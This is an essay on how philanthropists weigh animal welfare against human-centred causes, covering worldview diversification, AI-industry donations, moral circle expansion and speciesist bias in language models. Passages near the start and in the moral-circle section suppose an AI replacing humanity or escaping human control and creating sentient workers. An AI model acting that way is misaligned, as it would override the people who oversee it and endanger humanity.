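Total utilitarians have particular trouble explaining why it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to be happy, but an AI that replaced us might fill the galaxy with other AIs. If those AIs were sentient and content, a total utilitarian would have no obvious reason to prefer a human future.

One answer is that AIs with human-like goals are more likely to be conscious, or to care about creating conscious beings. Sceptics reply that aligned and unaligned systems will have similar architectures and learn from much the same human data, so if one is conscious, the other probably is too. They add that few humans are total utilitarians, and that when people create other sentient creatures on a large scale, it is mostly for food.

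Another answer is that AIs would probably not value what we value, so their future would be worse by our standards. This resembles Williams's defence of the human prejudice and raises the same question of whose standards these are, since humans disagree widely about values. Williams could say that we needn't be neutral about our own replacement, but a total utilitarian can't.

It is as hard to tell whether an AI system feels anything as whether a shrimp does, though for different reasons. Shrimp share a distant evolutionary history with us but can't describe their experiences. Language models describe experiences fluently because they learned from people who have them, so their reports are weak evidence. Supporters of AI sentience point out that leading theories of consciousness concern how a mind processes information, and don't require it to be made of cells. Opponents say that anyone who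 values AI civilisation as highly as ours needs evidence for doing so, and shouldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Since p could be tiny for an AI and r could be enormous, the formula for moral weight can produce almost any answer.

Making AI do what people want raises a moral problem if AI systems are moral patients, because it may mean training beings to serve us. The case for AI safety based on people alive now still holds, because eight billion people would have a strong claim not to die, alongside any claims AI systems have.

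### Whether the comparison shows a double standard

The table compares the premises of the human-centred causes with those of animal welfare. The last column is a judgment about published arguments, which no survey has counted.

| Premise | Who rejects it | What changes if it is false | How often supporters defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers abroad count as much as neighbours | Partialists, and most people in practice | Little, unless neighbours count over 255 times as much or strangers have no claim | Often, since Singer's pond |
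| Lives can be traded against income | Many of IDinsight's respondents | No finite weight can rank life-saving against cash | Often, with GiveWell's doubts on display |
| Donors may ignore effects on animals | Plant, Grilo | Nets look less good, and in some countries perhaps harmful | Rarely |
| Creating happy future people is good | Holders of person-affecting views | AI safety must rest mostly on people alive now | Often by philosophers |
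| The future will be good on balance | People who expect suffering to spread | Preventing extinction could do harm | Sometimes |
| A human future is better than an AI one | Some utilitarians | Total utilitarians lose much of their reason to prevent an AI takeover | Rarely in full |
| Animal suffering counts in its own right | Carruthers, and some effective altruists in private | Hen campaigns lose their direct value | Often by philosophers, briefly by campaigners |

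The best case against calling this a double standard is that everyone in the debate agrees that humans matter. A hen advocate who doubts longtermism still thinks a child's death from malaria is a disaster, but a malaria donor may sincerely believe that hens feel nothing. Arguments need a shared starting point, and the value of a living human is the only one every side accepts, so it is fair to ask anyone who adds a premise to defend it.

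This case works well for bed nets and for saving living people from AI, because the most contestable premises behind them either matter little to the decision or vary by a small factor. It doesn't cover the longtermist argument for AI safety, which adds trillions of future people whose moral claims many philosophers deny. The moral claims of future people and of hens both need an argument, and a movement applies a double standard if it treats the first as a starting point and the second as a special interest. Longtermists can avoid this charge by basing their argument on people alive now, but they then have to give up the claim that the future makes AI safety overwhelmingly more important than everything else.

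Grilo points out that GiveWell values a life equally in every country, although the vast majority of people care more about their compatriots. GiveWell is right not to let popular opinion settle that question, so it can't use popular opinion to defend leaving hens out altogether. It cites specialisation instead, but that doesn't justify giving hens a weight of zero.

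## How funders divide money between causes with different premises

GiveWell recommends only programmes for people, so it can leave hen welfare to other organisations. But Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and AI safety research, so it has to decide how much each should get. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

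Its answer has been worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of spending it all on the one judged best. Karnofsky set out the policy in the same 2016 essay that compared spending on hens with spending on bed nets. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, about values, or about how to reason when both are uncertain, and it is often hard to tell which.

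### Why Karnofsky wanted several bets

He began with the case against his own policy. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would ruin them, but a foundation whose grants fail suffers no comparable harm. A foundation that wants to do as much good as possible on average should apparently pick the worldview with the highest expected value and accept the risk of being wrong.

One reason not to put all the money into the best worldview is that a cause can only use so much money well. Karnofsky guessed that, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much to causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a foundation finds ten worldviews plausible and has enough money to fund all ten up to that point. Call the amount each one needs a share. A share does 1 unit of good under each of nine worldviews and more under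 the best one. The table compares putting all ten shares into the best worldview with giving one share to each.

| How many times as good the best worldview is | Good done if it gets everything | Good done if all ten get a share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 200 | 109 |

Spreading the money is better until the best worldview is nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky conceded that his argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. This is a problem for him because his own calculation suggested that the gap between helping hens and buying bed nets was probably enormous in one direction or the other. He replied that he also doubted the method of calculation and, after allowing for this, considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable. Someone who trusts the calculation more than he did has little reason to accept that reply.

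His other main argument doesn't need a common unit of good. If people who care about different things made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might decide that whoever ended up with a vast fortune would put some of it into each of the others' causes. By the rule of thumb about diminishing returns, a rich person who gave nine-tenths of her money to the others' causes would still do half as much for her own as if she had spent everything on it, and the others would gain far more than she lost.

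This protects hens only if somebody behind the veil cares about them. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that he could imagine extending the idea to the values of animals themselves, which would presumably give hens a much bigger share. As with Scanlon's trustees and Rawls's original position, the result depends on who takes part in the agreement.

Worldview diversification also has practical advantages for a foundation. If it has already hired people to work on a cause, it can expand quickly if it later decides that the cause matters more than it thought. It can also advise donors who disagree with it, and it has a better chance of seeing at least one of its long shots succeed. These advantages don't apply to most people, and Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better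 than the rest. So a donor who thinks it costs $2 to keep a hen out of a cage for a year can still give everything to bed nets without feeling that she has ignored the case for helping animals.

### Separate bars for hens and people

The usual alternative is to equalise marginal returns. A funder moves money from one programme to another until the last dollar does the same amount of good in each. This works well for choosing between bed nets and vaccines, but it requires a value for W when the choice is between bed nets and hen welfare.

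With worldview diversification, a funder can set separate budgets for animals and people, then require every grant to meet the standard for its own budget. Suppose the standard is one healthy year of life per $157 for people and four hen-life-years per dollar for hens. A hen campaign would get a grant if it achieved five hen-life-years per dollar, but not if it achieved three. Comparisons within the animal budget don't depend on how much a hen's year of life counts relative to a person's, so its staff don't have to agree on that.

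The two standards imply an exchange rate even if the funder declines to choose a value for W. At the margin, a dollar buys either four hen-life-years or 1/157 of a human life-year, and these are equally good if W is about 0.0016. If the funder believes W is higher, it could do more good by moving money to hens, and if it believes W is lower, by moving money to nets.

Emily Oehlsen described the foundation's practice in similar terms in 2023. It tried to equalise returns within human-centred work and within animal work, each with its own rough bar for funding, and did something more like worldview diversification between them. The foundation could compare the two directly, but it hadn't tested whether its frameworks gave consistent results when used that way, and it hadn't decided whether it ought to equalise returns across the two areas. If it decided to, she said, staff would get plenty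 of notice before budgets changed.

Ariel Simnegar calculated that animals had received an average of 17% of the foundation's near-term funding each year, and human causes the rest. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey would have given animals about 39%. Oehlsen had estimated that animal and human grants were within a factor of ten of each other, and one commenter, assuming that the animal grants were better, asked why human work should get several times as much money. Uncertainty about the estimate doesn't explain the larger human share, since the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

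Worldview diversification can explain why animals don't get all the money, but it doesn't by itself explain a 17% share. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that the foundation hadn't worked out how much each worldview should get. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, which could differ over the moral weight of animals and the value of future lives. The size of a bucket might depend on how likely the worldview is to be right, how much is at stake if it is, and what a fair agreement between the worldviews would require.

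These criteria can give very different answers. If probability alone decides, 17% suits a funder who thinks there is roughly a one in six chance that animals matter a great deal. But a funder who also considers the stakes has to estimate how much good hen campaigns would do if animals do matter that much, which raises W and the two envelopes problem again.

### What the foundation's leaders have said about chickens

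Simnegar complained that the leaders' statements were hard to reconcile. In 2017, Karnofsky wrote that his personal reflections counted against the idea that chickens merit moral concern. In 2018, he wrote that no existing evidence could justify high confidence that animals are not conscious in a morally relevant way.

He may have changed his mind, but the statements are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that chickens count morally believes they probably don't, but is far from sure. A 30% chance is more than enough to justify an animal programme, as the earlier examples of sceptical donors showed.

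Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied consciousness for the foundation, was even less certain in 2018. His 80% prediction interval for the value of a year of a chicken's life ran from 0.00005 to 10 human years. At current prices, cage-free campaigns would then do between 0.04 and 8,600 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. Muehlhauser had little confidence in his guesses, and a funder that took them seriously could hardly choose between the two by calculation.

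Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, has said that he doesn't find hedonism very compelling. He thought that most plausible arguments for it end up as arguments for spending more on farm animals, so his doubts about hedonism help to explain why he didn't favour that. He has also acknowledged that his theory of what the foundation should maximise is underdeveloped. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism would cut an animal's weight by only about two-thirds, which would not be enough to close a large gap.

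The foundation had also granted Rethink Priorities $315,500 in 2021 for research on moral weights, and then didn't use the results. When a commenter found this puzzling, Carl Shulman answered that research can be worth funding even if it only slightly changes how a funder divides its money. The foundation had run a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI, and most of the winning entries gave reasons to treat AI as a lower priority, but the judges didn't have to agree with them. That is a fair defence of paying for the research, but it doesn't explain to outsiders what the foundation thought was wrong with the results.

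### The comparison with AI risk

Simnegar's sharpest objection was that the foundation had been much bolder elsewhere. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, it gave most of its longtermist money to reducing risks from AI, although many thoughtful people were more worried about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Simnegar asked why controversy should prevent animals from getting most of the near-term money when it hadn't prevented AI from getting most of the longtermist money.

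One answer is that the controversies are of different kinds. AI safety and pandemic prevention protect the same people, so a funder can compare them without deciding how much those people matter. The disagreement is mostly about how likely each catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it. Comparing work for hens with work for children also requires a judgment about how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a child's. A funder could therefore act on its best guess about the probabilities, but divide money between human and animal causes because it is unsure whose suffering counts.

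This answer works for dividing longtermist money, but the size of the longtermist budget depends partly on the claim that people who may never be born matter morally. Moore estimates that effective giving organisations directed three times as much money to global catastrophic risks in 2025 as to animals. Funders who hedge over contested moral claims should be able to explain why causes that rest on one such claim get so much more than causes that rest on another. Part of the reason is that AI endangers people alive today.

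The shares also depend on how a funder draws its categories. If it puts animals and living people in one near-term budget, animals compete with global health and lose. If it treats global health, animals and the long-term future as three worldviews and divides the money evenly, animals get a third. Karnofsky never promised an even division, but nothing in the theory determines which way of counting worldviews is right.

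Karnofsky also worried about the foundation's influence. He hoped it would advise many philanthropists, and thought that putting everything into animal causes would greatly reduce its chances of doing so. Simnegar accepted this but pointed out that giving animal causes a majority of the near-term budget would fall far short of giving them everything. AI risk had been a niche concern too, and funding it hadn't driven donors away.

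Later events partly support Simnegar's comparison. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a training programme for AI safety researchers, which then had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now takes about 100 people at a time, and its organisers report that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in the field. So an early grant to a contested cause can improve a funder's standing. But AI systems became impressive enough to change people's minds about AI, and no similar change in hens seems likely to win people over to animal welfare.

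Berger also reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through the foundation in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. As their share grows, the foundation stands to lose more money by alienating them. But some of them may give because the foundation takes animals seriously, and Karnofsky had given that as a reason to diversify.

The objection about diminishing returns is stronger. Only about $300 million a year goes to farmed animals worldwide, and if grants rose suddenly, funders would soon run out of good projects and experienced people. Simnegar therefore proposed increasing the animal budget over several years. However, one of the foundation's programme officers had said that her team was turning down projects that would probably do a lot of good.

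A manager at one of the four largest animal funds later estimated that the four could use about $120 million more in 2026. She expected the money to do roughly as much good as cage-free campaigns, give or take a factor of ten. If it did only a tenth as much, it would still do about 29 times as much good as bed nets using Rethink Priorities' median weight for a chicken, but only about a fifth as much using a weight based on neuron counts. Diminishing returns are a good reason to stop funding work on hens for someone who weights animals by neuron count. Someone who accepts the median would have to expect returns to fall much further before stopping.

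### The 2026 budgets

Coefficient Giving gave away over $1 billion in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, partly because it invited proposals on specific topics and approved them more quickly. Berger estimates that the foundation's work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals and will improve another 10 billion over the next decade if the reforms last, but he doesn't say how much the foundation spent on this work.

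The largest increase has gone to global health. In December 2025, the foundation committed $175 million for 2026 to the programmes GiveWell recommends, and has since raised this to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, made because it expects much more philanthropic money for such work in future. It has also announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity will also receive some of the foundation's future gains from its AI and biosecurity investments.

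To keep animals' share of the near-term money at 17%, the foundation would have to spend about $205 million on them alongside the $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes, even if it spent nothing else on people. By Moore's estimate, all effective giving organisations together directed about that much to animals in 2025. The animal share has therefore probably fallen this year.

A falling share for animal charities doesn't necessarily mean that anyone at the foundation now cares less about hens. Animal charities can't absorb hundreds of millions of dollars at short notice, as malaria programmes can. GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

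Berger writes that the foundation has usually tried to equalise returns within cause areas, and sometimes across them, but still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews. Because nearly every fund is getting a bigger budget, he wants to focus less on these trade-offs and more on building ambitious new projects. This makes sense when good projects are scarcer than money. But if the animal funds could use another $120 million, then that much of the increase for global health could have helped hens instead.

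### Money from the staff of AI companies

A new group of donors may matter more to animals than any decision at Coefficient Giving. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported in late July that donors tied to the AI industry had given about $40 million to help farmed animals since January. The figure comes from Lewis Bollard, who has run Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme for a decade. In August, *The AI Windfall* (Bollard, 2026) added that many of these donors planned to give much more, though nobody yet knew how much.

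Fore traces much of the interest to August 2025, when Bollard appeared on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who is popular with people who work in AI. They discussed the billions of animals in extreme confinement and how little philanthropists spend on them compared with climate change or global health. Patel then ran a fundraiser through FarmKind, a donation platform for ending factory farming, and offered to match the first $250,000. The campaign raised $2.3 million, and repeat donors have since given another $200,000. Patel and Bollard also held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI.

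The campaign's $2.5 million is a sixteenth of $40 million, and some of it came in before 2026. The interview may have inspired many of the other gifts, but those donors may also have come through the dinners, friends, or effective altruism, which has had followers at AI companies for years.

The sums could soon be much larger. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, got to know each other as doctoral students on a car journey, when they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good.

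It isn't clear how much of this will reach animals, and outsiders may have trouble finding out. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic is setting up its fund as a wholly owned company. A nonprofit foundation would have to give away a minimum share of its money each year and make its tax filings public. Other causes are also waiting for the money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) describes the next wave of AI safety funding as dependent on the same share listings.

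Animal advocates are already competing over how to spend their share of the money. In Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), an open letter to the AI industry and effective altruists, campaigners for plant-based diets ask for a different approach from the one that has won so many cage-free pledges. They argue that their plan would help animals, the climate and public health. Someone who gives hens very little moral weight could still support it for the sake of the climate and public health.

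Individual donors don't have to follow Coefficient Giving's policy. A programmer who gives away $1 million a year falls between the people Karnofsky thought should back their best guess and the foundations he thought should diversify. But if thousands of AI employees each back their best guess and disagree, their combined giving will be diversified without anyone planning it. The share that goes to animals will depend on how many of them care about animals and how rich those who do are.

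The published accounts suggest that most of these donors did not start giving because an argument convinced them that animals count, though some may have. Patel and Bollard's case was about scale and neglect, and it can't persuade anyone who gives chickens no weight at all. Patel has called the treatment of factory-farmed animals "one of the worst atrocities in history", which takes for granted that they matter. Bollard says that young people in AI are unusually willing to write a million-dollar cheque, which suggests that he spends little time at these meetings arguing that animals matter.

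The speed of the response fits this explanation. Donors used up Patel's $250,000 matching offer in less than two days, much faster than FarmKind had expected. An hour of conversation could have convinced some listeners that chickens matter morally, but most of those who gave so quickly probably believed that already and hadn't known where to send the money.

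## Whether to argue for animals' moral status or work around the disagreement

Donors at AI companies apparently needed little persuading that chickens matter, and campaigners for hens seldom argue the point. They appeal instead to the belief, which nearly everyone already holds, that needless cruelty is wrong. Since August 2026, some animal advocates have publicly argued that this approach is a mistake. They want the movement to spend its new money on changing how people see animals and what they eat.

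### How little a cage-free campaign asks people to believe

When a supermarket stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers can keep eating eggs and don't have to believe that a hen's pain counts as much as their own.

Suppose cage-free eggs cost three cents more each and a hen lays 300 a year, so that keeping her out of a cage costs shoppers $9 a year. If her life becomes 25% better, as Karnofsky assumed, the gain is worth 0.25W of a healthy human year. By MacAskill's figure, Britain's health service pays about $40,000 for such a year at the margin. At that rate, the better housing is worth its price if

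$$0.25 \times W \times 40{,}000 > 9$$

which holds when W is above 0.0009. A shopper who thinks one person counts as much as a thousand hens should accept the dearer eggs, and so should one who weights animals by neuron count. (The egg prices are only illustrative. If the extra cost were ten times as high, the shopper who counts neurons would refuse.) Campaigners can therefore leave moral weight alone, because almost any weight that people are likely to hold supports the reform.

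Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals Recap* (2026) concludes that pressing companies for better welfare standards has a strong track record and has been crucial to the wellbeing of hundreds of millions of animals. It also says that these reforms need a long-term strategy to produce lasting change. There is much less evidence that campaigns work when aimed at egg and meat producers, whose names the public doesn't know.

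This is evidence about what companies do, but an executive who signs a pledge to avoid bad publicity may think the same about hens as before. That may be partly why most companies with pledges due in 2025 weren't reporting any progress. If a company doesn't care about the hens, campaigners have to keep up the pressure until the cages are gone.

### The case for liberation and diet change

*EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, posted on the EA Forum in September 2026, urged effective altruists to fund the kind of work that cage-free campaigns avoid, and asked whether any other justice movement had ignored the fact that it was one. Liberation advocates want people to stop using animals, which is a much larger demand than better housing.

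Alistair Currie thought the post might be the most important for animals ever to appear on the forum. Currie complained that effective altruism had skewed the movement so far towards welfare reforms that its members no longer dared to say what they believed. Nick Laing, who is concerned with human poverty, suggested a sharper question: has any justice movement ever won without being a justice movement? Laing said that a thirst for justice kept them going personally, and that effective altruism supplied the cost-effective means.

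British abolitionists used both strategies. They spent their first twenty years campaigning against the slave trade and left slavery itself for later, so a justice movement can ask for much less than it wants. They also asserted moral status in their emblem, which showed a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Cage-free campaigners could likewise ask a supermarket for one change in housing while saying openly that hens matter morally in their own right. The two strategies conflict only when the open claim puts off people who would have supported the reform.

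Beyond Cage Free, the open letter to the AI industry, went further than the forum post. In *A Fork in the Road* (Laddi, 2026), a podcast interview with the letter's organiser, Anita Krajnc, the host quotes its demand that the new AI money move from "welfarist reforms toward plant-based initiatives". Laddi, who signed the letter, says there is evidence that cage-free campaigns don't help anyone. That is hard to believe, because the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how much time farmed animals spend in pain, found that hens endure far less pain in cage-free housing than in cages.

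A more troubling criticism is that charities that help design farms make farming animals more profitable. *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) describes a nonprofit called Frontier Husbandry that is hiring people to run a commercial chicken farm. It will buy day-old chicks, keep them for six weeks and sell them for slaughter, and donors will cover the cost of experiments that an ordinary farmer wouldn't risk. Suppose a new system cuts each bird's suffering by 20% but makes chicken cheap enough that farmers raise 25% more birds. Total suffering then stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

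A utilitarian would want to know those two percentages before deciding. Someone who agrees with Regan that animals have rights wouldn't need the figures, because on that view raising birds for slaughter wrongs them however comfortable they are. So animal advocates' disagreement is partly about moral status too. They agree that chickens have it, but disagree about whether people may still eat them.

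These disagreements have already hurt people's feelings. After its January media campaign, the donation platform FarmKind apologised to the staff of Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet that month. In the apology, quoted in a comment on *Reflections on Farmkind's January media campaign*, FarmKind acknowledged that it may have deeply demotivated people working on diet change. In October, the hosts of Our Hen House's *The Hen Report* (2026) discussed the tension over messages that condemn factory farming without asking anyone to eat fewer animals.

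### Whether people can be argued out of eating meat

The evidence on diet change is discouraging. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 41 randomised studies of ways to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products, with about 87,000 participants. Some tried persuasion and others changed how menus or canteens presented the food. On average, they reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations. If consumption follows a bell curve, that moves an average person from the 50th percentile of meat eaters to about the 47th.

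Animal Charity Evaluators gives a plausible reason why changing people's diets may be harder than turning them against cruelty in farming. An appeal to eat less meat implies that listeners are doing something wrong and asks them to make a sacrifice, so they become defensive. It also gives the counterargument that people can oppose factory farming as a system without anything changing for animals, whereas someone who stops eating chicken reduces the number of chickens that suffer.

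Changing what people eat might also change how they think about animals. Bruce Friedrich, who ran the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition succeeded partly because many people no longer had a selfish stake in slavery. Similarly, he expected that if plant-based or cultivated meat replaced conventional meat in most people's meals, it would be much easier to convince them that the animals' suffering matters. *Re: Some thoughts on vegetarianism and veganism* also finds it plausible that eating less meat helps people to care more about animals, though it acknowledges doubts about the quality of the research.

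If Friedrich is right, advocates may persuade people of animals' moral status soonest by waiting to argue for it until people have less to lose by agreeing. That would favour spending on better meat substitutes ahead of welfare reforms and open argument.

But somebody has to make the argument. Cage-free campaigns depend on staff and donors who already care about hens, and many of those people came to care because of a book, a film or a friend. Simnegar, for example, changed position only after years of reading. Randomised studies that measure what the average participant eats a few weeks later can easily miss one reader in a thousand who goes on to give a million dollars. It is hard to know how much of the campaigns' success to credit to earlier advocacy, and a charity evaluator that counts hens per dollar will probably give that advocacy no credit.

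### Moral circle expansion as a cause in itself

Some advocates care about persuasion less for the sake of today's hens than for the sake of beings who may exist centuries from now. They call their cause moral circle expansion, meaning work to make people or institutions extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, made the best-known case for it. (Jacy Reese Anthis is the advocate who, as Jacy Reese, wrote the article for newcomers to effective altruism.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

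1. Humanity could last a very long time and spread far beyond Earth, so the future could contain an enormous number of sentient beings.
2. How good that future is depends on how those beings live, as well as on whether there is a future at all.
3. There is a significant chance that many of them will fall outside the moral circle of whoever holds power.
4. Attitudes may become fixed, so people have to widen the circle before that happens.
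5. Hardly anyone is working on this, so additional effort could achieve a lot.

The first step is ordinary longtermism. In the second, Anthis differs from longtermists who focus on preventing extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a bad one is worth −100, and there is an 80% chance that humanity survives. If a surviving future has a 55% chance of being good, its expected value is 55 − 45 = 10. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Raising the chance that the future is good by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.6, or 16 times as much. The table varies the two assumptions that matter most.

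| Chance that a surviving future is good | Value of a bad future | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −100 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 95% | −100 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The numbers are made up, but Anthis' view is close to the top row. He thinks the expected value of the far future is near zero and calls the assumption that it will be very good "tragically unexamined". Optimists belong near the bottom row, where survival is slightly more valuable.

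80,000 Hours argued that even pessimists should want civilisation to survive, because later generations will have more time to study whether it should expand or shrink. Anthis answered that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones. Survival helps only if later generations are likely to choose well, which the argument was supposed to show.

Anthis worries mostly about beings other than farmed animals. He expects factory farming to disappear eventually because it is an inefficient way to make food. His example is a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and can suffer, but has no face or voice that would move anyone to pity. Powerful beings might use huge numbers of such minds as workers or experimental subjects, or even torture them to threaten a rival who cares about them. He thinks concern will probably keep spreading to appealing animals such as elephants, but he is much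 less sure it will reach minds like the mining program.

The step about fixed attitudes explains why the work would be urgent. A company might build lasting values into a very powerful AI system, or human colonies might travel too far apart to influence one another, and after that persuasion would have little effect. If attitudes never become fixed, the work is less urgent, and people could also lose whatever concern for animals they had gained. By contrast, researchers might have to solve the technical problem of AI alignment only once.

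Anthis thought technical research was generally easier than changing society and called this the strongest argument on the other side. Someone in the table's top row should prefer alignment work only if gaining a point of survival is more than 16 times as easy as gaining a point of quality. In the second row, it would have to be only about twice as easy. The comparison is also less simple than the table suggests, because an AI that escaped human control might create sentient workers of its own instead of leaving the universe empty. Alignment would then affect the quality of the future too.

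His claim that few people work on moral circle expansion depends on what counts as working on it. In 2018 he knew of one organisation in effective altruism explicitly devoted to it, his own Sentience Institute. But the field is larger if it includes farmed animal charities. The leading ones had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the $6.6 million then spent on AI alignment.

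### Gregory Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had promised Sentience Institute $1,000 if Anthis published the essay, argued against it in the comments. He wrote that if you start from a future in which AI has produced a dystopia and work backwards, there are relatively few points at which wider moral concern would have made the crucial difference.

AI designers may not need wider moral concern to build an AI that behaves well, because designers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learns values well enough to avoid repeating their mistakes. Wider concern may also not be enough, since designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish in other ways, cut corners in a race with a competitor, or make a technical error. Lewis agreed that less speciesist designers would be better, other things being equal. But he thought their attitudes would matter as much as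 AI safety research only if it were nearly impossible for flawed people to build an AI that behaves well.

This lowers the value of moral circle expansion but doesn't eliminate it. If the size of the moral circle decides only one in ten of the futures that could go either way, persuading people does a tenth as much good as the last column of the table implies. In the top row, it then does 1.6 times as much good as survival work, down from 16 times, and in the other rows it does less good than survival work.

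Anthis, by contrast, had guessed that wider concern would matter in somewhat more futures than alignment research would, including those where advanced AI never arrives, or arrives so slowly that making it safe is easy. AI progress since 2018 has made both of those less likely. However, as Hutchinson described, many longtermists now worry more about the quality of the future than about extinction, and that shift supports Anthis's second step.

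Lewis also objected that effective altruists' work at the time to widen the moral circle was poorly suited to preventing AI dystopias. Persuading a supermarket to change the eggs it sells is a very indirect way to influence an AI designer. Anthis' prediction that factory farming will disappear makes this objection harder to answer, since campaigns for hens would then be useful mainly as practice in caring about beings unlike ourselves. An advocate who took the long view seriously would probably care less about whether a reform came in 2025 or 2030, and more about avoiding a backlash and including insects and artificial minds.

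AI donors gave $40 million to help farmed animals in the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that some people close to the technology already care about animals. Persuading people in AI therefore looks more feasible than it did in 2018, but also less neglected. Nobody knows whether the donors are the people who decide how AI systems behave.

### Whether AI should be neutral about animals

Anthis defined alignment as making an AI system behave as its designers want, which leaves open what they ought to want. Many people in AI safety see this neutrality as a strength. People who disagree about hens, abortion or God can all support making AI systems do what their operators intend. A company that trained its own moral opinions into a system used by millions would also gain a great deal of power.

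The objection is that a system can be neutral between people without being neutral about animals. An AI that follows its owner's wishes will run a poultry farm the way the owner likes. The hens' wishes don't count, just as they don't count in Carruthers's agreement among rational agents, because someone decided who takes part before the process began. If such systems come to manage most farms and laboratories and help write most laws, today's attitudes to animals could last much longer than they otherwise would.

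Defenders of neutrality can reply that reflection will correct those attitudes. Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If the case for animals is as strong as its supporters believe, people who think for longer should come to accept it. They may need to give animals only a little weight. Sparing a hen from a cage costs $9 a year, which can be worthwhile even if a hen has less than a thousandth of a person's moral weight, and a richer society with better technology could avoid most cruelty even more cheaply.

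This reply is quite persuasive about farmed animals but less so about Anthis' asteroid miners, whose suffering might be useful to their owners and expensive to avoid. It also depends on somebody doing the reflecting. Economic pressure could settle the matter first, and Anthis suspected that people's current views would influence the result even under a scheme like Yudkowsky's, since the AI has to start from somebody's values.

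Trying to change other people's values can also look uncooperative. Anthis answered that nobody had ever told him they liked to keep their moral circle small. He thinks people hold narrow views about animals casually and are often happy to change them, unlike their religion or their love of their families. This is probably true of views on whether animals have any moral status, but much less true of views on how much they count. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, most people put humans first even when told that a chimpanzee had the better mind, and Williams defended this preference after much reflection.

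### How language models treat animals

Neutral training might already be teaching AI systems ordinary attitudes to animals. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) pointed out that developers were eager to remove sexist and racist patterns from language models but made no such effort for animals. It found that the training text tends to deny that animals have minds.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 language models from six families. (Nair (2026), in *Speciesist Bias In Large Language Models*, dates the peer-reviewed version to 2026.) They had an AI model write 1,003 statements expressing speciesist attitudes in everyday language, and checked them by hand. In one, the speaker praises a soft new pigskin jacket. They asked each model whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong.

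On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong most often (49%), followed by those about hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). That order matches Western custom fairly well. Newer models weren't reliably more critical. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet classified 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements as wrong.

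The 34% measures bias only for someone who already thinks all the statements are wrong. A person who accepts that pigs have moral status might still see nothing wrong with leather. So the result shows that the models don't share the researchers' view of these practices, but it can't show that the models are mistaken.

On a speciesism questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, American adults averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose between two sinking boats, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults showed in the earlier study by Wilks and colleagues.

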